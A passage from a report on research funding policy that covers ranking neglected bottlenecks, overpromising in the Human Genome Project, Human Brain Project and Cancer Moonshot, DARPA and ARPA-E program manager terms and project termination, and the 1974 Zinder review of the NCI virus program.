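| Cells that have spread start growing years later | 5 | 12,000 | 2% | 240 |
| Patients miss out on treatments that work | 10 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
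| Organs full of tumors fail | 0 | 15,000 | 0.1% | 15 |

The foundation could take $20 million from work on primary tumors and divide it between cells that have spread and patients who miss out on treatment. If the last dollars spent on primary tumors do about as much good as the next ones would, the foundation would avert 80 fewer expected deaths from primary tumors and 540 more from the other two problems. The money does the most good on the easiest problem in the table, but ease should count only for how much it helps the mission. Organ failure kills the most people but should get almost nothing, perhaps $1 million for a few researchers to look for a workable approach.

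The cost of drawing scientists into a new field can change how problems rank. If the foundation had to pay four times the usual price to attract people to the study of cells that have spread, $10 million would buy a quarter of the work and avert about 60 expected deaths, so earlier detection would be a better use of the money. The foundation might then start with a few million dollars for tissue samples, antibodies and doctoral students, and expand once there were people to hire.

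The chances of success are the least reliable numbers in the table. If the true chance for cells that have spread were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, the expected benefit would fall to 24, below that of primary tumors, and nobody can reliably tell those two chances apart in advance. The table is therefore useful for finding large mismatches but not for fine rankings. A foundation would do better to divide a fixed share of its funding, say 20 percent, among several neglected bottlenecks than to spend that share entirely on the top row. It should also record who made each estimate, so that in five years it knows whose judgment to trust.

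The reserve needs protection because reviewers can easily fill it with familiar work. Stoeger and colleagues found that research funded by NIH exploratory grants, which require no preliminary data, was as concentrated on a few genes as the rest of the literature, with 5 percent of genes accounting for half the publications. Funders should therefore name the bottleneck in a call for proposals, not just ask for novelty.

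A funder can also limit how many teams it pays to pursue the same promising lead. In Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment, the harm from revealing a medium-value gem shrank when only three of the five players could profit from the same mountain, and vanished when only one could. In real research the limit should be at least two teams, because another laboratory has to check the result.

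## Promising results to win funding: from the Human Genome Project to later moonshots

A funder needs to know how likely researchers are to solve each problem in order to rank them, and the people best placed to estimate this are often the applicants. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, but competition inflates promises even when everyone is honest. Suppose six teams propose projects that are each actually worth €1 billion, and their estimates of that value vary at random with a standard deviation of €400 million. A funder who picks the two highest estimates will expect an average of about €1.38 billion per project, because it has picked the teams that happened to guess too high.

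The promise then affects the work. Politicians and journalists judge the program by it, whether or not it was a good measure of progress. Managers prefer results they can show before the next renewal. If the promise proves unrealistic, leaders who say so risk their budget and their colleagues' jobs, so it is safer for them to reinterpret the promise. The damage depends largely on whether the program itself has to deliver what its leaders promised.

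### What the Human Genome Project had to deliver

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion units of human DNA. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) gives the original terms as 15 years from 1990 and an estimated $3 billion. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, specified that the final sequence had to be at least 99.99 percent accurate, that scientists had to assemble the short pieces into long ones, and that the results had to be free to everyone within 24 hours.

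The planners also set intermediate goals that were useful in themselves, such as a map of genetic markers to help scientists find disease genes. Researchers finished the map a year early, with four to six times the detail that the 1990 plan required. In 1998 the project's leaders moved the target date for the full sequence from 2005 to 2003, and met the new date at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The sequence covered about 92 percent of the genome. Most of the rest was repetitive DNA that the machines of the time could not read, and another group of scientists completed the sequence in 2022.

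As a tool, the sequence made research much cheaper. Collins's laboratory and several others had found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989 after years of work that cost an estimated $50 million. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, wrote that a good graduate student could by then do the same in a few days.

### What Collins forecast for 2010

In the 1999 lecture, Collins illustrated the medical promises with an imaginary 23-year-old smoker named John who visits a doctor in 2010. John takes 15 genetic tests and learns a week later that his risk of lung cancer is six times the average and his risk of heart disease two and a half times. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and the news about lung cancer persuades him to quit smoking. In 2000, Collins presented a slide with six shorter predictions for 2010.

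| Forecast for 2010 | By 2010 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Slide: tests that predict a dozen conditions | Available | Available for many more |
| Slide: ways to lower the risk of several of them | Available | Available for more |
| Slide: many primary-care doctors practice genetic medicine | Most patients' care had not changed | Still largely the work of specialists |
| Slide: genetic testing of embryos is common and its limits are in dispute | True | True, and some companies also estimate embryos' risks of common diseases |
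| Slide: a US ban on genetic discrimination | A 2008 law covered jobs and health insurance | The law still omits life and disability insurance |
| Slide: access remains unequal | True | True |
| Lecture: gene tests reliably show a healthy person's risk of common diseases | Companies sold tests of limited value | Tests are better, but not routine |
| Lecture: doctors match preventive heart drugs to a healthy patient's genes | Not routine | Not routine |

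Collins judged in 2010 that all six predictions on the slide had come true "with some caveats." Joyner and Paneth (2019) reached the opposite verdict in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, but they were judging the lecture, not the slide. The slide's predictions were mostly about what would be available, and one was that something would go badly. The lecture's prediction was that a patient would be healthier, which is much closer to the mission of medical research. Collins conceded that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals."

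Biology turned out to be more complicated than Collins assumed in his lecture. He expected about 80,000 human genes, four times the number now known. Common diseases depend on many genetic differences with small effects, and by 2010 large studies had explained only a small part of their inheritance. John's story also had a weakness that was visible in 1999, since doctors could already advise smokers to quit without a DNA test.

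The promised date has moved too. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction of disease and drug response to reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so." HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* (2010) reported that Collins then expected most of the revolution "in the next 10 to 20 years." His explanation was that people overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do later. This may well be right about genomics, which has contributed to several good cancer drugs and, since 2023, an approved gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. But someone who accepts it as a general law can treat every missed deadline as a sign that the technology is on course.

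President Clinton said in 2000 that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases." Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence* points out in Clinton's defense that neither he nor the researchers promised miracle cures by 2010. Collins thought Clinton was wise to give no date. It was wise politically, but it also means nobody can ever show that the promise has failed. Collins's dated forecasts, even the wrong ones, were more useful because they could be checked.

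These promises did little harm to the Human Genome Project itself because its deliverables did not include better health. Its managers could end the project once they had finished the sequence and shown that it met the specification.

### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, had simulated a tiny column of rat brain tissue containing about 10,000 neurons. At a TED conference in 2009, he said a team could build a human brain in ten years. By 2012 his plan was one of six proposals competing for two European Union awards of up to €1 billion each. Markram (2012) presented it in *Scientific American* with a timetable that included a complete rodent brain in 2014 and a complete human brain in 2023. He said the simulation would help scientists study autism, test drugs and design better computers. Nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion connections, so Markram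 planned to discover the rules by which a brain grows and use a supercomputer to generate the connections from those rules.

The proposal won, but most participants thought a full simulation was unlikely within the ten-year timetable, according to *Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023), an account by a neuroscientist who took part in the first phase. Frégnac writes that delivering what they had promised was "probably, in most minds, not mandatory." The project's written aims also differed from its public mission from the start. The contract put more emphasis on databases and computing than the winning proposal had, and *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone et al., 2024) quotes the grant application's aim as building a computing infrastructure and "ultimately" emulating the brain's abilities.

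The conflict became public within a year. In June 2014 the project's leaders submitted a plan for the next phase that dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behavior, along with 18 laboratories. On July 7 more than 150 neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), in which they criticized the project's narrow approach and poor governance and asked for a transparent review. If the review could not meet their conditions, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual investigators, and they threatened to boycott the projects that member states were to fund alongside the main one. More than 800 scientists eventually signed. Zachary Mainen, one of the organizers, complained in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* that "contrary to how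 it was sold," the project had no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works.

In March 2015, all but two members of a 27-scientist mediation committee agreed with the critics on almost every point, according to Scientific American. They told the project to choose a few concrete objectives it could reach in the time available, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and describe its mission honestly. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) adds that they wanted the simulation broken into smaller parts and criticized the concentration of power in a few leaders, notably Markram. The same month, the Commission's reviewers told the project to "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations," as quoted in The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed*. The board had already voted to replace the three-person executive committee that included Markram.

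The simulation of a rodent brain was overdue by then. In October 2015 Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, out of some 200 million in a rat's brain. The Human Brain Project turned increasingly to brain imaging, simpler models of whole brain regions, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data, software and computing services for brain researchers.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that it had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Its scientists had mapped about 200 brain regions in detail and built computer models of individual patients' brains to guide epilepsy surgery. A trial of these models had enrolled 356 people. As the project closed, the consortium wrote that a full replica of the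 brain was not achievable and did not seem "of clear practical use." The project's vision paper, *The coming decade of digital brain research*, describes its 2013 aim as a deeper understanding of the brain, which almost any neuroscience would serve.

Final assessments of the project differ. Pipa and colleagues, an expert panel appointed by the Commission, were strongly positive. They credited the project with over 3,000 publications and 12 new companies, and found that it had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using and contributing to EBRAINS. Frégnac found the results disappointing for the money and saw no change in the main ideas of brain science. Frégnac also explains that such judgments are hard to compare because the project revised many of its objectives along the way and the Commission often changed the reviewers at each phase,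 so nobody applied the same standard throughout.

Both verdicts can be right, because the panel mostly assessed the infrastructure and Frégnac was looking for a theory of the brain. The infrastructure exists, and the Commission granted it another €38 million in January 2024 to develop services until 2026. But attracting institutions to a platform is weak evidence of progress toward the promised brain simulation, because many of those performance targets would have been just as easy to meet if the simulation were impossible.

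### The Cancer Moonshot

American politicians returned to cancer with the Cancer Moonshot, which Barack Obama started in 2016 and Joe Biden relaunched in 2022. *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) describes it as an effort to eliminate cancer, but its official targets were more modest. The 2016 target was to make ten years' progress in five, which nobody could measure. The 2022 target was to cut the cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years, which is far more precise than the old promise of a cure by 1976.

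Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years is still very ambitious, because it requires an average fall of 2.7 percent a year. Between the 1991 peak and 2023 the average was about 1.3 percent, and at that pace the rate would fall by only 28 percent by 2047. A fair judgment of the Moonshot would therefore count only the reduction beyond the old trend.

It is too early for that judgment, since the American Cancer Society's latest death rates are for 2023. Political support has been less durable than the target. In 2016 Congress authorized $1.8 billion over seven years, which ended in 2023. Biden left office in January 2025, 22 years before the target date.

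### Whether big promises are worth it

In *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?*, Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis (2016) object to a range of promises based on the idea that more knowledge of genes and cells, combined with information technology, will transform health. They write that biomedical researchers have pursued this idea for decades. Their objection extends to electronic health records, for which the US government had paid providers $34 billion in incentives by April 2016, more than ten times the planned cost of the Human Genome Project.

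Such an idea could survive poor results because universities build centers around it and train students in its methods, and those people later review the grants. They can also attribute any shortfall to a lack of data. When genetic studies accounted for little of the inheritance of common diseases, Collins predicted that better technology would find most of what was missing. His prediction was scientifically reasonable, but a funder who accepts this kind of answer every time will never stop funding the idea.

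Defenders of big promises reply that modest ones don't raise the money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the Human Brain Project, doubted that the project would have won funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it." If he is right, without Markram's timetable Europe might have had neither the brain atlas nor EBRAINS.

The same contest provides some evidence against this. The other winner was a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, whose leaders promised industrial applications. According to Frégnac's account of its final report, the project delivered 60 to 70 percent of the specific applications it had promised. The comparison is not entirely fair, because graphene is much simpler than a brain and the project commissioned the study of its own economic benefits. Still, the example shows that a project could win up to €1 billion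 with promises it could mostly keep.

Exaggeration may also have cost the Human Brain Project money. According to the open letter, the second phase was to receive about €50 million a year from the Commission and another €50 million, mostly from member states. But over the whole project, only about €201 million came from outside the EU budget, roughly half the EU's contribution. National budgets may explain this, but a public protest by hundreds of neuroscientists probably made it harder to raise money.

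Money raised by a big promise would often have gone to research anyway. Henrekson and colleagues complain that advocates of missions ignore what else the money could have funded, and the open letter named one alternative, grants from the European Research Council. The reply is strongest where a promise brings in money that would otherwise have gone to something other than research. Even then, researchers who exaggerate use up trust that other researchers will need later.

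### How to make a safer promise

Applicants should separate what they will deliver from what they hope will follow, as the Human Genome Project's planners largely did. Each statement needs a date, a probability, and a result that would count as failure. For the Human Brain Project in 2013, the list might have looked like this, with invented probabilities:

| Statement | Date | Probability | What counts as failure |
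|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverable: a free public atlas of 200 brain regions | 2020 | 90% | Fewer than 200 regions, or restricted access |
| Deliverable: a simulated piece of rat cortex predicts new recordings better than simpler models do | 2017 | 40% | No improvement on recordings the modelers had not seen |
| Hope: a whole rodent brain simulated cell by cell | 2019 | 10% | The model is incomplete or fails the same test |
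| Hope: a whole human brain simulated cell by cell | 2023 | 1% | As above |
| Hope: a treatment that doctors adopt because of the simulation | 2035 | 5% | No such treatment in use |

A 40 percent chance of success may justify a large grant if the result would be valuable enough. The funder should say so when it makes the award, so that a failure does not look like a broken promise.

The funder can also score the probabilities. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks a project has a 5 percent chance but claims 90 percent can expect a penalty of 0.77, compared with 0.05 for stating 5 percent. This works only if applicants make many short-term forecasts and the scores affect their next grant, because a bad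 score in ten years will not deter an applicant who can get €1 billion today.

So the funder also needs estimates from people who don't stand to gain. In 2013, the Commission could have started with a cheap, anonymous survey of the project's own scientists. If Frégnac is right, it would have learned before it paid that most of them did not expect the simulation to work.

Finally, the funder and the researchers should agree beforehand where the money will go if a hoped-for result isn't achieved. The Commission could have specified that, if the simulated rat cortex failed its test in 2017, the remaining simulation money would go to the atlas, the data services and cognitive neuroscience. Markram's team could then have reported the failure without ending the project, and the move to infrastructure would have followed a published plan instead of a revolt.

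## Limiting managers' terms and ending projects: DARPA and its imitators

A plan for ending a failed project only works if someone is willing to carry it out, and the people running the project seldom are, because their jobs depend on the project. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky new technology for the US Department of Defense, leaves much of the decision to end a project to program managers who will leave within a few years whatever happens to it. Other American agencies and several foreign governments have copied DARPA's methods. DARPA had a large part in creating the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS, but it is much harder to show that its managers' short terms contributed to those successes.

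### From hiring to handover

The United States founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to avoid being surprised again. By 2018 it had about 100 program managers and spent about $3 billion a year on research by companies, universities and other outside teams.

DARPA hires scientists and engineers as program managers for three to five years, and can do so outside the usual civil service rules. In its own account of its success, DARPA (2016) calls these short terms probably the most distinctive feature of its culture, and mentions that managers' ID badges show the date their job ends. Managers who can't make a career at the agency have less reason to keep a program alive to protect their jobs, and less time to grow attached to the teams they fund.

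The new manager looks for a gap by asking military officers what they need and scientists what has recently become possible. Starting from a need should protect the program from the streetlight effect. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, has worked in much the same way since 2009. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes an ARPA-E program on storing electricity for the grid that considered only technologies projected to cost $100 per kilowatt-hour. The managers chose that figure because storage at that cost would transform the electricity industry, although nobody could yet achieve it.

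The manager then has to persuade the agency's leaders, using a list of questions known as the Heilmeier catechism. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, asked roughly this:

- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and where does that fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- Who cares, and what will change for them if you succeed?
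- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

Asking "Who cares?" ties the program to the mission, and asking about tests makes the manager define failure before the agency spends any money. Adam Russell, a former DARPA manager, writes in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology) that managers often need months to answer the questions credibly. He has also seen people use the questions to justify decisions they had already made by instinct, which defeats the purpose.

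DARPA's managers choose the teams without outside peer review, because the agency worries that reviewers mark down new ideas. This frees a program from the preferences of its scientific field, but it also gives the manager a great deal of power. Managers often fund several competing approaches.

The teams report every quarter and have to meet go/no-go milestones. Heilmeier insisted on these, as did Tony Tether, who ran the agency from 2001 to 2008, while directors in the 1960s and 1990s relied more on choosing the right people. DARPA cites ALASA, a plan to launch small satellites from an aircraft, as an example of a project it ended. Tests showed that the fuel was dangerously volatile, and commercial companies were already making launches cheaper, so DARPA stopped developing the vehicle at the end of 2015. When a manager's term ends before the program does, the successor has no loyalty to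 the original idea or teams and should find it easier to cut them.

If the technology works, another organization has to take it over. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) traced how products of DARPA research reached the military in the 1990s. About 60 percent went straight to the armed services' purchasing organizations, 30 percent went through companies that put in their own money, and 10 percent went through the services' laboratories.

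### What ARPA-E's records show

Outsiders have rarely been able to check how this works at DARPA. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academic researchers who had ever worked in its internal archives. ARPA-E has been more open, so most of the numbers come from there.

ARPA-E collects peer reviews, but its managers, whom it calls program directors, are free to disregard them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and 165 completed projects. They checked whether each project would have been chosen if every program had funded the same number of proposals but picked those with the best average scores. By this test, 55 percent of the completed projects would have missed the cutoff. The share would have been about 69 percent if scores had played no part, so the directors agreed with the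 reviewers to some extent. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose the ones reviewers disagreed about, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. The main exception was projects with an especially low score from one reviewer, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what happened to the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E turned down, so nobody knows whether the directors chose better than the reviewers would have. But the directors overruled the reviewers about half the time without an obvious short-term loss.

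The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that directors rated each project every quarter as green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (has missed a major milestone and may not recover). They gave green ratings in 55 percent of quarters and red in 7 percent. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, about 6 or 11 percent of the total, depending on which of the assessment's two counts of completed projects is right.

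Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E's program directors changed budgets and timelines more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. This fits the idea that active managers catch failing projects. But Azoulay and colleagues report that directors expanded budgets and timelines more often than they cut them, and that the average project gained $200,000 and half a year. ARPA-E was far more likely to revise a project than to end it.

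Revising a milestone is often sensible, since a team may learn that the original target was pointless or too easy. But revisions can also let a project drift from its goal while it is still rated on track. The reasons for a change would show which had happened, but ARPA-E did not record them systematically. Writing a sentence of explanation for each change would have taken almost no time.

The National Academies found no sign that ARPA-E was failing, and thought it far too early to judge its effect on the energy system. About half of its projects had led to published papers, 13 percent to patents and a quarter to further funding. These figures are proxies for progress on ARPA-E's mission, which includes reducing emissions and energy imports.

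### Whether the short terms matter

No study isolates the effect of term limits. ARPA-E's directors all served on similar terms, so researchers cannot use its records to compare different terms. Azoulay and colleagues list varying the length of terms as an experiment that these agencies could still run.

The closest evidence concerns handovers at ARPA-E, where 70 percent of projects changed directors at least once. After controlling for project size, project length, and type of organization, the National Academies found that these projects were no more likely than others to be terminated or to finish on a red rating, and were more likely to produce a patent application. Changing directors therefore seems to do little harm, though directors give the ratings, and a lenient successor could hide some damage. This evidence does not show that a director who must leave after three years makes better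 decisions than one who can stay for ten.

An official from another Energy Department office, where managers typically stay for a very long time, told the National Academies that the managers had developed constituents, which inhibited debate over what to fund. This is one person's opinion, but it describes the problem term limits are meant to prevent.

Other favorable results apply to ARPA-E's methods as a whole. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports Anna Goldstein's finding that startups patented at twice the rate after an ARPA-E award, even after accounting for other influences. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the methods depend on one another. If so, an agency that copied only the short terms might gain little. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. All four members of Azoulay's team worked on the National Academies assessment, including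 Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who did its statistical analysis.

Short terms create a conflict of interest, because managers come from the organizations that apply for the money and often go back to them. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025), a preliminary study, matched DARPA payments from 2012 to 2019 with managers' biographies. Recipients where the manager had once worked or studied received an average of $16 million to $20 million, depending on the period, compared with $3 million to $5 million for the rest. These connected recipients also produced more patents and more citations in the three years after the funding began. The advantage persisted after controlling for their earlier patents and DARPA funding, and it did not appear in programs run by managers with no such connection.

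Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers know things about their former colleagues' abilities that outsiders do not, and that the benefit of this knowledge outweighs any favoritism. That may be right, but patents are a weak measure of military usefulness, and the study covers where managers came from, not where they hoped to work next. At ARPA-E, if a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director handles the review and manages the project. This precaution seems worthwhile even if their conclusion is right.

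### Stopping four projects out of ten

A typical ARPA-E program might give ten teams $3 million each. Suppose each team spends $1 million a year for three years, and the manager stops four of them after the first year. That frees $8 million, enough to fund two new projects of the same size with $2 million left over.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how well the manager can tell after one year which projects will succeed. Russell puts the unofficial consensus on success rates at 5 to 30 percent of programs. Suppose that two of the ten projects would succeed if they ran to the end, so the program can expect two successes if the manager stops nothing. If each new project also has a 20 percent chance of success, spending the $8 million on new projects yields about 0.53 expected successes.

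| Chance that a given winner is among the four stopped | Expected successes lost | Expected successes gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.53 | 2.53 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.53 | 2.33 |
| 27% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| 40% (the manager draws lots) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.73 |

Drawing lots to choose which four teams to stop is worse than stopping none, because it wastes the $4 million those teams have already spent and has a two-in-three chance of stopping at least one of the two winners. Finishing an old project costs $2 million and running a new one costs $3 million, so a manager should stop a project that is a little behind the others only if its chance of success has fallen below two-thirds of a new project's chance, which here means about 13 percent.

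The calculation treats all successes as equally valuable. In a program like DARPA's, one success may be worth more than all the rest together, and the most ambitious project may well look the worst after a year. Its managers should therefore be slower to stop ambitious projects.

ARPA-E rated its projects every quarter, and 61 percent never received a red rating. A rule that ended every project at its first red rating would therefore have stopped about four in ten, including some that had several red quarters in a row but recovered and ran to the end. A red project had roughly a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter. But a better rating doesn't mean a project succeeded, so ARPA-E may still have been too lenient.

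An agency could randomly select a few of the projects it has decided to end and fund them anyway, to find out how often it ends projects that would have succeeded. In the example, each would cost $2 million. The agency would also need permission to keep the money it saves, because a manager who has to return the $8 million has little reason to end a project. In the 1960s DARPA could carry uncommitted money over to the next year.

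Reviews can also slow a program down. The Department of Energy has a separate program that pays private fusion companies when they reach agreed milestones. According to *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026), the department had trouble finding expert reviewers without conflicts of interest, and reviews and payments tended to take months instead of weeks. Most companies found the reviewers' criticism extremely valuable, but many felt that reviewers delayed decisions by asking open-ended questions that went beyond the agreed criteria. A milestone should be specific enough for a reviewer to confirm quickly, and broader advice should be kept separate from the payment.

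### What short terms cost

One DARPA office director estimated that the agency replaces a quarter of its managers every year, and with that much turnover it loses knowledge of past work. DARPA presents this as an advantage, because people who remember a failure may insist that something is impossible after it has become possible. Attempts to hide aircraft from radar, for example, had limited success until the 1970s, when new materials and computer-controlled flight made stealth aircraft practical. But someone who remembers why an attempt failed is also the best person to notice when the reason no longer applies. Support contractors, who help new managers take over existing programs, probably hold much of the knowledge of past work at these agencies.

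Forgetting also makes it harder to get a technology into use. In a study that DARPA paid for, the Potomac Institute judged the agency's record of handing over products impressive but concluded that high turnover among managers made handovers harder. The problem is worse in energy, where a technology can take decades to reach the market and an ARPA-E project lasts about three years. The Energy Department's fossil fuel office went on to fund only 3 of 15 projects from an ARPA-E program on capturing carbon dioxide. A representative of that office called its coordination with ARPA-E "poor and partial."

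A manager with a three-year term also has a reason to prefer problems that will show results in three years. Designing a program can take 18 months and its projects then run for about three years, so many managers, including good ones, will have left before the final results arrive. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a program's failure doesn't necessarily affect its manager's next job.

Russell worries that whole agencies face the same temptation. Their supporters want dramatic technology within months, so leaders may pick problems with fairly straightforward solutions that will make the agency look good. He calls this "solvationism" and thinks it can be a sign that an agency has started to exist for its own sake. In this report's terms, it is tractability substitution leading to goal displacement. Russell offers this as a prediction, with no data. He suggests that agencies test it by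 estimating each project's risk in advance and checking whether as many fail as they expected.

The strongest counterexample to the argument for short terms is Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program from the late 1940s until 1982. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955, and the program kept its purpose for the next three decades. Rickover's long tenure also didn't stop him from abandoning a reactor design. When the liquid-sodium-cooled reactor in the Navy's second nuclear submarine gave trouble, he had it replaced with the water-cooled type used in the *Nautilus*. After Rickover retired, the government set the term for his job at eight years, much longer than the terms of DARPA's managers.

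Rickover's program differed from DARPA in ways that probably made long tenure work. It built one kind of machine for one customer, and a fault in a reactor might not appear for years, so it helped that the person who approved the design was still there to answer for it. DARPA bets on many separate projects, and a manager who stayed for thirty years would probably keep betting on the same ones. Rickover's program is only one case, but a funder whose mission needs decades of work on a single system shouldn't assume that DARPA's term limits would suit it.

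### ARPA-H and ARIA

Two newer agencies have adopted most of the model. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which Russell helped set up in 2022, hires program managers for renewable three-year terms. Its version of Heilmeier's questions includes one about how people might misuse a program's results.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which opened in 2023 and has a program on AI safety, also appoints its program directors for fixed terms. The directors publish the argument for a program and invite criticism before they choose teams, which lets outsiders object that the program is aimed at the wrong problem. The law that created ARIA protects it from abolition for its first ten years, which should make it easier for ARIA to admit failures. ARPA-E, by contrast, has had to plan each year for the possibility that Congress would cut its budget to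 zero, according to the National Academies.

As of 2026, both agencies are too young to show whether short terms keep them on their missions. A new drug commonly takes a decade or more to reach patients, so several generations of ARPA-H managers will have left before the results are clear. Either agency could learn something sooner by randomly offering new managers three-year or six-year terms, then comparing how often each group ends projects and how many of its technologies come into use. With a few dozen managers, this comparison would detect only a large difference.

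## Using outside reviews and community surveys

In 1964 the NCI put a few of its officials in charge of looking for viruses that cause human cancer. They had almost as much freedom as DARPA's program managers, but they didn't serve short terms. Ten years later, a committee of outside scientists concluded that the program had come to exist partly for its own sake. Reviews like that one usually follow a wave of complaints. Astronomers and particle physicists instead review their whole fields every ten years or so, whether or not anyone has complained.

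### How the virus program chose its contractors

By the early 1960s, scientists knew of several viruses that cause cancer in animals, and the polio vaccine had shown what a determined campaign could achieve. The NCI set out to find a human cancer virus and develop a vaccine against it. The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that he had looked for the discovery that persuaded scientists to back this plan and found none. He compared the program to a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there." According to Medical Xpress (2019), the program cost more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project.

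The program, which the NCI called the Special Virus Cancer Program from 1969, paid for research only through contracts. *Special Virus Cancer Program* (Wade, 1971), an investigation for the journal *Science*, examined how officials awarded them. Three branch chiefs each controlled between $6 million and $9 million a year, while the NIH committee that reviewed virology grants had $6 million in total to distribute. Two of the chiefs, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, also used contracts to extend their own laboratories.

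A panel reviewed each contract. Huebner's panel had nine members. Two were NCI staff, and six were outside scientists who together held $2.1 million in contracts from the program. Only Wallace Rowe, from another NIH institute, was independent. Members of one panel told Wade that they could vote yes without giving a reason but had to justify a no vote in writing, and that an abstention counted with the majority. They often received the paperwork on the morning of the meeting.

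Nearly all the scientists Wade interviewed outside the program's management asked to remain anonymous, many because they feared losing funds. Huebner said that discoveries were coming 10 to 20 times faster than they would have without the program. A scientist close to the program said that grants could have bought the same results for a sixth to a tenth of the cost, and nobody had the evidence to settle the disagreement.

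### The Zinder report

In 1973 the National Cancer Advisory Board, which advises the NCI's director, asked nine scientists under the geneticist Norton Zinder to review the program. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* reported their findings in March 1974. The program spent $42 million on 131 contracts in fiscal 1972 (its managers later gave the year as 1973). Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts. Renewal was almost automatic. The committee described goal displacement in almost the same words that sociologists use. It wrote that the program seemed to have become an end in itself, "its existence justifying its further existence," and that its targets had become fuzzy since 1964 while its budget kept growing.

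The committee did not want to close the program or cut its budget. It thought that viruses probably did cause some human cancers, and it wanted the NCI to keep supplying laboratories with standardized viruses, cells and animals, which ordinary grant committees would not have funded. Its main recommendations concerned who got the money:

- The NCI should end all current contracts over three years and let any scientist compete for new ones.
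- People from outside the NCI should form a majority on every review panel, and most should at first be new to the program.
- Panels should see every proposal, and nobody should overrule them without giving a justification.
- NCI staff should stop writing contracts that paid other laboratories to support their own work.

The program's managers defended it in a reply that the Cancer History Project has republished. They said that 14 reviewers voted on each project by secret ballot, and that the 131 contracts supported about 600 professionals, who with their colleagues had published 1,183 papers in a year. The average was $70,000 per professional, the same as the NCI's average virology grant outside the program, so the money may have been less concentrated than the number of contracts suggests. But neither the number of scientists nor the number of papers measures progress toward a vaccine.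 The managers promised an advisory committee of outsiders and a new pool of 60 reviewers, with people from outside NIH in the majority at every meeting.

The reviewers had interests too, since they came from the academic community that wanted the money moved to grants, which its members were well placed to win. Rowe was one of the nine, and Wade had reported that two scientists in the program had risked depriving Rowe of credit for an important technique. The finding about conflicts of interest is still sound, because anyone could check it by comparing the lists of panel members and contracts. The committee's opinion that some of the research was poor deserves more caution, because it depended on the reviewers' own standards.

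### What changed by 1980

The Board adopted the recommendations and asked four members, led by Harold Amos, to see that the NCI carried them out. In June 1974 Amos reported that it was too early to tell, and the Board's chairman extended the group's work by at least a year. By July 1975, according to The Cancer Letter's *Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due in Three-Four Years; Virus Research Opportunities Described*, the program had its first outside advisory committee, two new committees to review contracts, and a branch to run the contracts separately from the NCI's own laboratories.

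The money moved more slowly. The Cancer Letter's *Virology Contract Phaseout to Cut $5 Million in FY 1980* gives these figures for virus contracts:

| Fiscal year | Contracts ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1975 | about 44 (the peak) |
| 1978 | 37.4 |
| 1979 | 32.1 |
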